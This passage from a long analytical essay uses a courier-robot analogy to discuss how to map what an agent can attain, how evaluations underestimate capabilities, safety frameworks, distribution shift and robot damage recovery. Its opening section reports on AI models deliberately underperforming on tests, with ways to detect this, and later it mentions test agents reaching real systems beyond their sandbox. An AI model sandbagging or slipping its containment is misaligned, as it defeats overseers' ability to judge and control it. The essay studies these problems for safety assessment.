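A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still reasonably attribute most gaps in practice to poor testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated, a real gap that was not strategic. In the blind test by Taylor and colleagues, even unrelated prompts raised the scores of benign models. Poor elicitation is a sensible first guess when a score later improves, but some observations would count against it.

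The most direct evidence of deliberate underperformance is a score that changes with the stakes. The company could ask the robot for ten parcels each day, telling it on some days that delivering more than eight will close the gate and on others that delivering fewer than ten will. If the robot falls short only because the request is badly worded, it should do so equally often under both notices. If it delivers eight under the first notice and ten under the second, poor wording can't explain the difference, although the robot might be treating each notice as an implied instruction and obeying it. Equal results are less informative, because a robot that disbelieves the notices would ignore both.

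A score below chance is harder to explain innocently. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test for such scores from clinical assessments of people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options gets about 25 right, and has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting ten or fewer. Such a low score suggests that the person knows the answers and avoids them. But small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 58% of its answers as E or F. A model can do that without knowing any answers, and doing so can leave its score near chance, so a score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. An uneven spread of answer positions might be a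 better sign of it.

Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt deliberate underperformance and raise the model's score. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score when their models were withholding and 1.04 times when they weren't. That difference is too small to show whether a model is withholding in a particular case.

Recovery through training gives a stronger signal, provided that the supervisor knows how often honest agents improve from the same training. For the robot with a one in six chance of being able, suppose one demonstration restores 90% of withholding robots but also teaches the shortcut to 10% of those that lacked it. If the score rises, the chance that the robot was withholding becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05), or 64%. If it doesn't rise, the chance falls to about 2%, lower than any number of ordinary failures could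 bring it. The 90% and 10% rates are invented, and a supervisor would have to estimate them from models whose abilities are already known.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the task being tested, which addresses both poor elicitation and withholding, so developers don't have to determine which one is present. The cause still matters for outcomes that nobody can demonstrate. If the problem was poor elicitation, a better request may help with those outcomes, but an agent that was withholding on the tested task may keep withholding on other tasks, as Oak did when trained only on other tasks.

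## What it costs to underestimate an agent's reach

When the courier's map omits the shortcut, the company loses two parcels a day, but the neighbour could lose a flower bed. The cost of an error depends on whether the supervisor is looking for something to order or for something to prevent:

| Error | If the outcome is a target | If the outcome is a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| False inclusion | The order fails, usually in plain sight | The company builds a fence it doesn't need |
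| False exclusion | The company misses parcels it could have had | Nobody guards against the harm until it happens |

If the list of targets includes one the agent can't reach, people usually discover the mistake when someone orders that target. The failure can still be expensive if the company has promised the result to a clinic, or if the outcome takes years to measure.

Nobody orders the robot to trample flowers, so an omitted hazard is never tested that way. The company sees only that the robot has stayed out of the garden, not whether it can't enter or just hasn't done so yet. If the robot would enter on one day in 500 on average, there is still an 82% chance that it would stay out for 100 days in a row.

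### Why one cautious map can't do both jobs

Let A be the attainable set. An *inner approximation*, I, is a set guaranteed to lie inside A, and an *outer approximation*, O, is a set guaranteed to contain it:

I ⊆ A ⊆ O

If the supervisor picks a target from I, some policy can deliver it. If a harmful outcome lies outside O, no policy can bring it about, so nobody has to guard against it. But the supervisor can't use I to rule out hazards, since an outcome outside it may still be attainable, or use O to promise that a target can be reached, since an outcome inside it may be unattainable.

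Suppose the company installs a flower meter, but its robot has never entered the garden. Every policy on the map then shows trampling on 0% of days. The map correctly records what the robot has done, and the supervisor can safely order anything on it. But the gate has no lock, so an outer approximation has to include trampling on up to 100% of days. It will also overestimate how many parcels the robot can deliver. If the company knows only that the robot makes one trip a day and that its rack holds 12 parcels, the outer approximation extends to 12, and a supervisor who orders 12 will not get them.

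Engineers often call a low estimate "conservative". If the company shrinks the map's outline by a tenth, its delivery promises become safer, but its list of hazards gets shorter. Expanding the outline lengthens the list but makes the promises riskier. The company therefore needs a smaller outline for promises and a larger one for hazards. The supervisor shouldn't promise any outcome that falls between the two, and should consider guarding against every harmful outcome there.

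### The case for pessimism

There is a good argument for low estimates when the supervisor is choosing what to do. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study an agent that learns only from a fixed set of records. In their example, the agent can take any of 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and each of the others 1%. The records contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

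An agent that picks the action with the best average will almost always pick a bad one. The first action has almost certainly failed at least once in its 10,000 trials, so its average is below 100%. At least one of the other 999 almost certainly succeeded on its only trial, so its average is 100%. A pessimistic agent compares lower bounds on the success rates instead, so it picks the first action. With 95% confidence, one success in one trial supports a success rate of at least 5%, while about 9,900 successes in 10,000 trials support at least 98.8%.

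Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimate. Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The left side is what the supervisor loses by trusting the estimates. The minimum is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated, while the maximum is small only if no option is badly overestimated.

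Suppose we measure the courier robot's value in parcels delivered per day, and the shortcut delivers ten while the night route delivers eight. If the supervisor thinks that the shortcut delivers only three and is right about everything else, the company uses the night route and loses two parcels a day. It would lose the same two if the estimate were zero. But if a broken counter records 11 parcels a day for idling, the company leaves the robot in the depot and loses all ten. An accurate estimate for the night route limits the loss from underestimating the shortcut, but not the loss from overestimating idling.

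Pessimism helps only if it lowers estimates more where the data are thinner. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large number from every estimate changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same. Pessimism can also reduce performance. In Freeway, one of four small video games they tested, the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the ordinary method came close to the best possible score on some of the data sets.

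### Why the argument doesn't cover hazards

The bound measures only the loss from the option the supervisor chose. Underestimating an option often does no harm, because the supervisor picks another that is nearly as good. But a hazard can arise without the supervisor choosing it. Roadworks might divert the robot past the garden gate, a customer might word a request badly, or a thief might send the robot in on purpose.

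Nor can one correct estimate make up for the others. Knowing that the robot could fall into the pond doesn't protect the flower bed. If H is the set of harmful outcomes and M the set on the map, the expected harm from the omissions is roughly

sum of p(h) · L(h), over every h in A and H but not in M

Here p(h) is the chance that harm h happens when nobody guards against it, and L(h) is the resulting loss. Each omission adds a term to the sum, and correct entries elsewhere on the map do not offset it.

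A defender of pessimism could reply that the company should include the flowers in the value it estimates. Buckman and colleagues advise readers to "behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be", and for the neighbour a worse world is one in which the robot can do more. The reply is fair and shows that assuming the worst makes sense for both jobs. That assumption leads to a low estimate of ability when more ability would be welcome and a high one when more would be dangerous.

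But their algorithms do only part of this. They compare policies by estimated value, so with a flower meter they could steer the company away from a policy that might trample the bed, but they don't list what the robot might do under a policy the company didn't choose. Buckman and colleagues distinguish their goal, a good expected return, from research that seeks safety guarantees, although they note that the mathematics is closely related.

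### How a missing hazard goes unguarded

If the map leaves out the garden, the robot apparently can't go there, so nobody labels training runs that cross a flower bed. Without those labels, the company can't limit the share of such runs the way Low and colleagues limit labelled side effects. Once the robot is in service, the gate has no sensor because the company puts sensors on the routes it knows about, and the supervisor has no reason to fence the garden. The testers use the same map, so they don't test the gate, and next year's map leaves out the garden too.

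If the robot then discovers the shortcut, the meters will show ten parcels delivered with less energy. If no meter tracks the flowers, the company will see its results improve before it sees any damage.

Some AI developers have written policies for using tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for dangerous capabilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with predetermined warning levels. If the model's scores stay below those levels, an internal advisory group may conclude that it hasn't reached a threshold and recommend no further action. A test that underestimates the model can therefore leave it without the safeguards that apply at that threshold.

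An underestimate can also carry over to later models. Under the same framework, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. As checks on this, the advisory group considers evidence beyond the scores and can order deeper research, and OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But these checks help only if someone suspects that the scores are too low.

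General safeguards depend less on a list of hazards. A wall around the depot keeps the robot away from the flower bed, the pond and anything else nobody thought to list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of such safeguards, including closed test environments, monitoring and mechanisms that block actions. But a wall also relies on an estimate of the robot's abilities, because it works only if the robot can't get over it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in 2026, agents under test reached real systems that the test designers had thought were out of reach, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

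### One model, two scores

Testers can also underestimate an ability they are trying to measure, because the result depends on how they run the agent. A language model needs a *harness*, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These were the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

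| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Standard harness scored lower at maximum effort even though its run cost about $26,000, compared with $17,000 for the other. The effort setting hardly mattered with the other harness, but someone who had only the Standard results might conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to do well at these games.

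OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the explanation.

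Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A supervisor assigning work should use the score from the harness the agent will have on the job. When listing hazards, the supervisor should start from the highest score under any harness a user could plausibly build, and even that may be too low. Astra's results show that a competent tester can miss a large part of what a model can do, but they come from closed puzzles with fixed rules, so we can't use them to estimate how far other tests underestimate a dangerous ability.

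### Margins in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for underestimation by treating any single attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound. It calls for tests that approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, using its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If a model deliberately underperforms, testers can either find a way to overcome this or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise score. That passage doesn't explain how to calculate the bound.

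OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the point about lower bounds and adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is in effect an outer approximation, since a hazard counts until someone rules it out. The framework also says that some tests can help rule a threshold out. A lower bound can't do this by itself, so any such conclusion depends on the size of the margin, for which the framework gives no general figure.

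OpenAI applied the rule to Astra before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. The company had listed the hazard 25 days before it was confident that the hazard was real, though this single case doesn't show how often the rule produces false warnings.

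According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, another AI developer, gave specific figures for its margin in an early version of the policy, such as a sixfold buffer and using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced these with more general requirements, including one to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. It explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should separate current models from a threshold.

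The puzzle scores show why a fixed margin may be too small for one test and needlessly large for another. To get from the Standard score to the Provider Adapter score, a tester would have to multiply by 1.6 for Astra at maximum effort and by 5.6 at low effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores under OpenAI's two settings differed by a factor of 2.9. Anthropic's buffer wasn't a multiple of test scores, but any fixed margin has the same problem.

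Critics doubt that general commitments are enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomes the new research categories of deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, but worries that it could be hard to notice when a model undermines its safeguards and that OpenAI has no real plan for this.

### What needless caution costs

A supervisor who guards against everything also wastes money. Suppose a fence costs €200 and always works, and replacing a trampled flower bed costs €3,000. The fence is worth building if the chance of trampling is above 200/3,000, or about 6.7%. After many failed tests, the robot that might be withholding had a one in six chance of being able to take the shortcut. That justifies a fence if a robot that can take the shortcut would trample the bed more than 40% of the time. But if the company fences 50 other gardens where the chance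 of trampling is only 1%, it pays €10,000 to prevent an expected €1,500 of damage.

When the possible loss is very large, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a safeguard costs $200 million and would fully prevent a $200 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand.

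Safeguards for AI models place a noticeable burden on developers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model is at the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has relaxed some rules that turned out to be too strict. Its original policy required stronger protection for any model that could replicate and adapt on its own, but the company later decided that the levels of this ability it had first considered didn't justify that protection. Under the October 2024 version, reaching those levels led to more testing and faster preparation instead. Anthropic also found that running comprehensive tests every three months left its teams less time to improve the tests, so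 it extended the interval to six months.

Companies don't often discover such mistakes on their own. A fence that the robot never approaches appears to work, so unnecessary restrictions can go unnoticed for as long as missing ones.

Too many warnings can also lead people to ignore them. Suppose the robot enters the garden on two of its 250 working days, and a sensitive alarm catches 95% of those entries but also goes off on 20% of the other days. The guard gets about 50 false alarms a year and about two real ones. If he starts to ignore half of all alarms, the chance that he responds to a real entry falls to 47.5%. A less sensitive alarm might catch only 80% of entries but go off falsely on 2% of days, or about five times a year. If the guard still answers every alarm, this one protects the flowers better.

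## When the agent or its environment has changed since the map was made

In spring, the neighbour puts a lock on the garden gate. The courier company still uses the map it made in winter. Every entry in that map was correct when the company recorded it, including the maximum of ten parcels a day and the attainable target (9, 5.25). Without the shortcut through the gate, the corners of the attainable set are (0, 0), (6, 6) and (8, 5.5). The robot can now deliver at most eight parcels a day, so no mixture of its remaining routes averages nine, and half the area of the winter map consists of false inclusions.

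A map measures what one agent can attain in one environment at one time, and its witness policies can go out of date too. With the gate now locked, an order for seven to eight parcels using at most 5 kWh is still attainable, because the robot can take the night route on nine days out of ten and idle on the other. But a robot that was meeting this order by taking the shortcut on three days out of four will now spend those days in front of the gate. The robot that never found the garden had a faulty map that ended at eight parcels, and the lock has made that map accurate.

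### Which changes enlarge the map and which shrink it

Four kinds of change can make a map stale:

| Change | Courier example | What some policy could attain | What this robot delivers on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | It practises on snow | Stays the same | Grows, shrinks or both |
| New tools or scaffolding | It gets a larger rack | Grows or stays the same | Usually grows, but can shrink |
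| Changed environment | A gate closes or a bridge opens | Grows, shrinks or both | Grows, shrinks or both |
| Different starting situations | Half its days begin at another depot | Grows, shrinks or both | Grows, shrinks or both |

Training changes the robot's policy, but the attainable set already covers every policy in the class, so only the deliverable set changes. With practice, the robot may learn the shortcut, but it may also lose the ability to follow the night route if the new training never includes it.

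A new tool adds actions. As long as the agent can leave the tool unused, every old policy is still available, so the attainable set can't shrink. The same is true of better scaffolding, such as the harness that raised scores on the puzzle games. But the deliverable set can shrink, because a robot that always takes its larger rack, for example, may no longer fit through the gate.

Starting situations matter because a map of averages depends on how often each one occurs. If the robot starts in state s with probability μ(s), policy π produces the average

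sum over s of μ(s) · V^π(s)

Suppose half of the robot's days now begin at the second depot, which has a single road and a maximum of six parcels. The most it can average is ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8 parcels, even though nothing has changed at either depot. A trained agent may do worse than this, because it may never have practised from the new starting point. Reddy and colleagues' agents that had trained in one corner of the square never succeeded when they started from the opposite corner.

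Which use of the map suffers depends on whether the change lets the robot reach more or less than before. If a bridge opens, the company can still keep its old promises, but its list of hazards may be too short. A closed gate makes some promises fail and leaves the old hazard list at worst too cautious. The company should therefore revisit its hazards first after giving the robot a new tool. After further training, it has to check both promises and hazards, because the robot may have gained one ability and lost another.

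Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, instead classify changes by the part of the interaction that produces them. Their five sources, with examples for the courier, are the starting state (a different depot), what the agent observes (a dirty camera), how its chosen actions are carried out (a worn wheel that turns less than the robot commands), how the environment responds (a locked gate), and the reward. An outcome map has no reward, but a recalibrated energy meter would have a similar effect. They treat ordinary learning separately, since an agent can behave differently after training even when nothing around it has changed.

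They warn mainly about claims of robustness. In the benchmarks they reviewed and in their own grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best under every change. None of the studies they selected tested a change in observation or in how actions are carried out. A map that still worked after a change of depot may therefore fail when the camera gets dirty.

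The size of a physical change is a poor guide to its effect. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats freeing a single grid cell as a major shift. In one of its test worlds, a gate that was open during training starts closed and opens at the third time step. A map of this world would need to include time, because the shortcut through the gate is unattainable until the gate opens.

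### Choosing goals for a policy that keeps changing

An agent's own learning can make its map outdated. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level controller picks a goal every few steps, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. The controller learns from stored records of which goal it set, where the agent ended up and what reward the agent earned on the way. These records amount to an outcome map of the low-level policy. But the low-level policy is learning too, so the same goal may later lead the agent somewhere else.

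Suppose the courier robot's controller once set the garden gate as a goal, and the low-level policy turned too early and drove into the hedge. The policy has since learned to steer. The stored record still links that goal with a crash, so the controller avoids it even though the robot could now reach the gate.

One way to keep the map current is to stop the low-level policy from changing. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes learning the parts separately as the straightforward approach, and *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) reports that many modern methods decouple the training in some way. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach on a simulated four-legged ant, training the low-level policy for two million steps and then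 freezing it. Freezing worked well when the ant only had to gather apples, but it hurt on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needed new movements as it reached new places and the frozen policy could not learn them.

Their own method, HIRO, leaves the policy free to change and edits the records. For each stored stretch of behaviour, it looks for the goal that would make the *current* low-level policy most likely to take the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement the ant actually achieved, and eight random goals near that displacement. The best one minimises

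sum over i of ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the recorded action in state sᵢ, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current policy would take there given the candidate goal g̃ᵢ. The courier robot would now drive into the hedge only if it were told to go there, so HIRO changes the goal in the old record from "gate" to "hedge" to make the record match the robot's current behavior.

Ignoring the problem worked surprisingly well on the easier tasks. The correction mattered most on Ant Push, where the ant has to clear a block out of its way, and Ant Fall, where it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across.

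In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) present Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which relabels the same records in hindsight, as if a perfect low-level policy had been aiming for the place the agent reached. The controller's values describe this ideal policy, so they stay valid however the real one changes. In the terms used earlier, this controller learns something close to the attainable set, while HIRO's learns the deliverable set.

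Levy and colleagues address a weakness of the ideal map with *subgoal testing*. On a random share of goals, the low-level policy acts without exploratory noise, and the controller records a penalty of −H if the policy misses the goal within H steps. This penalizes goals that are too far away for any policy, about which the hindsight records contain no evidence. It also lowers the value of goals that a perfect policy could reach but the current one can't. This second correction is weak because the tests are much rarer than the hindsight records, so the controller's map stays optimistic. Agents without subgoal testing did significantly worse, and so did agents that counted misses that exploratory noise might have caused.

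Hierarchical Actor-Critic beat HIRO on three simulated tasks. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's controller may be unable to learn anything useful until its low-level policy settles. However, Hierarchical Actor-Critic also learned from hindsight goals, which HIRO lacks, so the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from handling stale records better.

Later researchers found problems with both corrections. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that the current policy can't reproduce the old actions exactly, even with the best replacement goal, so errors build up from step to step. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) object that relabelling attaches the evidence to a different goal. Once HIRO has changed "gate" to "hedge", the record is no longer direct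 evidence of what happens when the controller asks for the gate. They add that Hierarchical Actor-Critic works only if the reward doesn't depend on the path. Two policies may reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10, and recording only the place treats them as equal.

Liu and Jing's remedy uses single steps. If the robot turns left at the gate, its next position doesn't depend on which goal it was pursuing. Old steps therefore stay valid after the policy changes, and the controller can chain them with the current policy's actions to estimate what would now happen if it asked the robot to go to the gate. On Ant Fall, the method succeeded in 32.8% of trials, compared with 9.6% for the researchers' own run of HIRO. Over five pairs of runs, the 95% interval for the difference was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. Nachum and colleagues had reported 66% for HIRO, but that was for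 the best policy found during training, so the figures aren't comparable. The argument for reusing old steps depends on the environment staying the same, so old steps through the gate also become misleading once the neighbour locks it.

A controller can also avoid goals for which its map is unreliable. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) trains a network to predict where the low-level policy will end up after each request, and penalises the controller for choosing goals with widely scattered results. The controller therefore favours a junction that the robot reliably reaches over a nearby narrow doorway that it only sometimes gets through. With this addition, the agent outperformed HIRO in simulated ant tasks. The controller still needs the task reward to learn to avoid goals that predictably lead to failure, such as one that sends the robot into a hedge every time.

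### Revising a map after damage

An outdated map can still be very useful, as Cully and colleagues showed with a six-legged robot. Their map described the undamaged robot in simulation. Building it took 40 million simulated trials and roughly two weeks on one multi-core computer, so making a new map after each injury was impractical. Instead, the robot revised the old map using trials lasting a few seconds each.

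The revision uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each gait a predicted speed and a measure of uncertainty. Cully and colleagues apply it to the gap between the map and reality. After one trial of gait y, the new prediction for any gait x is very nearly

map(x) + k(x, y) · [measured(y) − map(y)]

When a gait does worse than the map predicted, the estimates for similar gaits fall too. The size of the drop depends on k(x, y), which is 1 when the two gaits are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for two gaits, and the robot tries one and reaches only 0.05. If the other gait differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for 25 percentage points more of the time, k is about 0.75 with the paper's settings, and that gait's prediction drops to 0.11. If the only difference is that one leg never touches the ground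 in one gait and always touches it in the other, k is about 0.06 and the prediction drops only to 0.28.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. As trials fail, the best remaining prediction falls, and so does the speed at which the search stops. These were the median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Gait found with the map | Standard hand-designed gait |
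|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 3 and 16 trials, or 24 and 134 seconds, so the slowest runs took longer than the two minutes stated in the paper's summary. In 2 of the 240 runs on the physical robot, the search reached its limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule. Recovery depended mostly on the map. Without it, an ordinary search of the same kind over the gait's 36 settings found no gait that worked.

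### What the recovery depended on

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) explicitly assumes that some good policies for the intact robot still work on the damaged one, so the map has to be partly right. When the robot lost a leg, large areas of the map were wrong, but gaits that had hardly used that leg still worked. *AutoQD* (2025) tested how many stored policies still performed well after a simulated robot's mass changed. Many failed, which its researchers consider natural because a diverse collection needs only some policies that still work. A severe enough change may leave too few. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a method that learned a collection of gaits on a physical robot and reused it after damage. In simulation, the method did better than two others when an upper-leg joint failed, but when a whole leg failed, one of the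 others, which keeps only near-optimal gaits, did better.

Revising the map can re-rank the stored gaits, but it can't add new ones. Each cell of the archive holds the fastest gait for the intact robot. If a gait is slow on six legs but excellent on five, a faster six-legged gait would have replaced it in the archive before the damage happened. The revised map may therefore leave out the best gait for the damaged robot.

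Trials also have to be cheap, quick and safe. Each gait took five seconds to test, and a camera measured the result. If the courier needed eight trials of a day each, it would miss eight days of orders. The original method placed no limit on what the robot might try. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) tested that method on a simulation of a damaged iCub, a fragile humanoid that costs around €250,000. The robot had to crawl as fast as possible, and a trial counted as unsafe if the contact forces crossed a threshold. A median of about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe.

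Papaspyros and colleagues' version also stores contact forces in the map and predicts them for each behaviour. It multiplies each behaviour's expected gain in speed by the probability that the behaviour is safe, then tries the one with the highest product. The median number of unsafe trials fell below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth, and the robot also found faster safe ways to crawl. That is a large improvement, but a real iCub might not survive ten unsafe trials. As Papaspyros and colleagues recognise, the safety predictions start from the intact robot, and a movement that was harmless before the damage may be dangerous once a shoulder is locked.

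Two papers from October 2026 address other parts of the problem. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) sets up a benchmark for soft robots in which every method gets one standard gait, nine trials and no map. Testing map-based methods on the same benchmark would show how much a map adds. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) examines how a gait behaves over repeated use and measures the final gait in a separate run, which guards against the optimizer's curse.

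### When to measure again

The simplest rule is to retest on a fixed schedule. If the company repeats its tests every 90 days and the neighbour locks the gate on a random day, the old map stays in use for another 45 days on average. Testing more often shortens the delay but takes days of work and, as Anthropic found, leaves less time to improve the tests. One advantage of a schedule over more complex rules is that the company also tests outcomes nobody has ordered lately.

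Another rule is to measure again after a set amount of training. This suits an agent that changes quickly in a stable environment, but it doesn't account for changes in the environment, such as a new lock or a larger rack. The amount of training is also an unreliable measure of how much the agent has changed. A single demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, and that is far too little training to trigger this rule.

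The robot of Cully and colleagues used a third rule: it adapted when its performance dropped by an amount the user had chosen. Such a rule reacts quickly if the change affects something the agent does often. Suppose the company has ordered (9, 5.25), and the robot meets the order by tossing a coin each day to choose between the night route and the shortcut. After the lock goes on, it always takes the night route and brings eight parcels a day. Under the old map, seven eights in a row have a probability of 1/2⁷, which is less than 1%, so the company could suspect a change within seven days. If the order had been (8.2, 5.45), which needs the shortcut on only one day in ten, it would take 44 days of eights for the probability to fall below 1%. If the order needed only the road, the lock would not affect the deliveries, and the company could never detect it from them.

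Quicker alarms are also more often false. Even with the gate open, the coin-tossing robot will bring seven or more eights in a row about once in a working year of 250 days. Waiting for ten in a row reduces this to about once in eight years, but delays the alarm by three days. Cully and colleagues leave to future research how to choose a threshold automatically and what effects triggering too early has.

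A rule that reacts only to drops will miss every gain. If the neighbour takes the lock off again, or the robot learns to open it, the meters may improve or stay the same, and the company has no reason to check its hazard list. One remedy is to compare behaviour as well as results. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) compares sequences of states and actions by the edits that separate them. The route "gate, garden, high street" differs by one replacement from "gate, bridge, high street", even if the robot brought eight parcels both days. In the paper's experiments, such measures could distinguish changed environments from unchanged ones under varying levels of noise. The company would need reference sequences from before the change, and it could still see only the routes the robot takes.

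After an alarm goes off, the company has to work out what changed. A maximum that falls from ten to eight could mean a locked gate or a second depot. Here the company could tell which from the daily figures, because a locked gate produces eights and two depots produce tens and sixes. In general, though, Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying the source of a change from the data alone as an open problem.

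A slow drift in the environment can suddenly change an agent's behaviour while barely changing how much it can attain. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, point out that theory often measures how much an environment changes but overlooks how it changes, although near-ties between actions can make the best one switch abruptly. Suppose a robot always takes whichever route delivers the most parcels. The night route delivers 8, and snow on the garden path has held the shortcut to 7.9. As the snow melts, the shortcut rises to 8.1. The most the robot can deliver has risen by only a tenth of a parcel, which is easy to miss, but the robot now crosses the flower bed every day, where before it never did.

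Zhang and colleagues use recent experience to estimate how fast the environment is drifting and how close the best actions are to a tie. Their agents learn or plan harder when either rises, and they kept up better than agents with fixed settings, especially where conditions oscillated or the best action often switched. The courier company could similarly test more often wherever two routes perform almost equally well but only one is harmless. Between full tests, it could rerun the witness policy for each promise it still has to keep, and send someone to try the gate. Some statistical bounds also adjust as their predictions begin to miss, and they belong with the other bounds on the attainable set.

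## Inner and outer bounds on the attainable set

A supervisor can act on an inaccurate map if its errors have a known limit. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build the inner approximations that promises need and the outer approximations that hazard lists need. Each bound comes with a proof, and the proofs assume things that learning doesn't always provide. (In the courier examples below, the neighbour has unlocked the gate again.)

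### Inner sets from reference policies

If the robot may randomise among policies, the convex hull of a few exactly known outcome vectors is an inner approximation of the attainable set. Dima and colleagues use the fewest policies that can give the hull any area or volume. For d metrics, this takes d + 1 *reference policies*, whose outcome vectors form the corners of a *reference simplex*.

Suppose the supervisor asks for five parcels a day on 3.75 kWh, and the company knows only about idling, the road and the night route. The request falls inside the triangle formed by these three options, so the robot can meet it by idling on a third of days, taking the road on a sixth and the night route on half. The triangle covers only half of the attainable set, but the company can meet this request without learning about the garden.

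To find suitable policies, Dima and colleagues start from a point x that they want to enclose:

1. They pick a random direction and work backwards from the end of the episode to build a policy whose outcome lies roughly in that direction from x.
2. They average the directions that lead from the outcomes found so far back to x, and build the next policy in that average direction.
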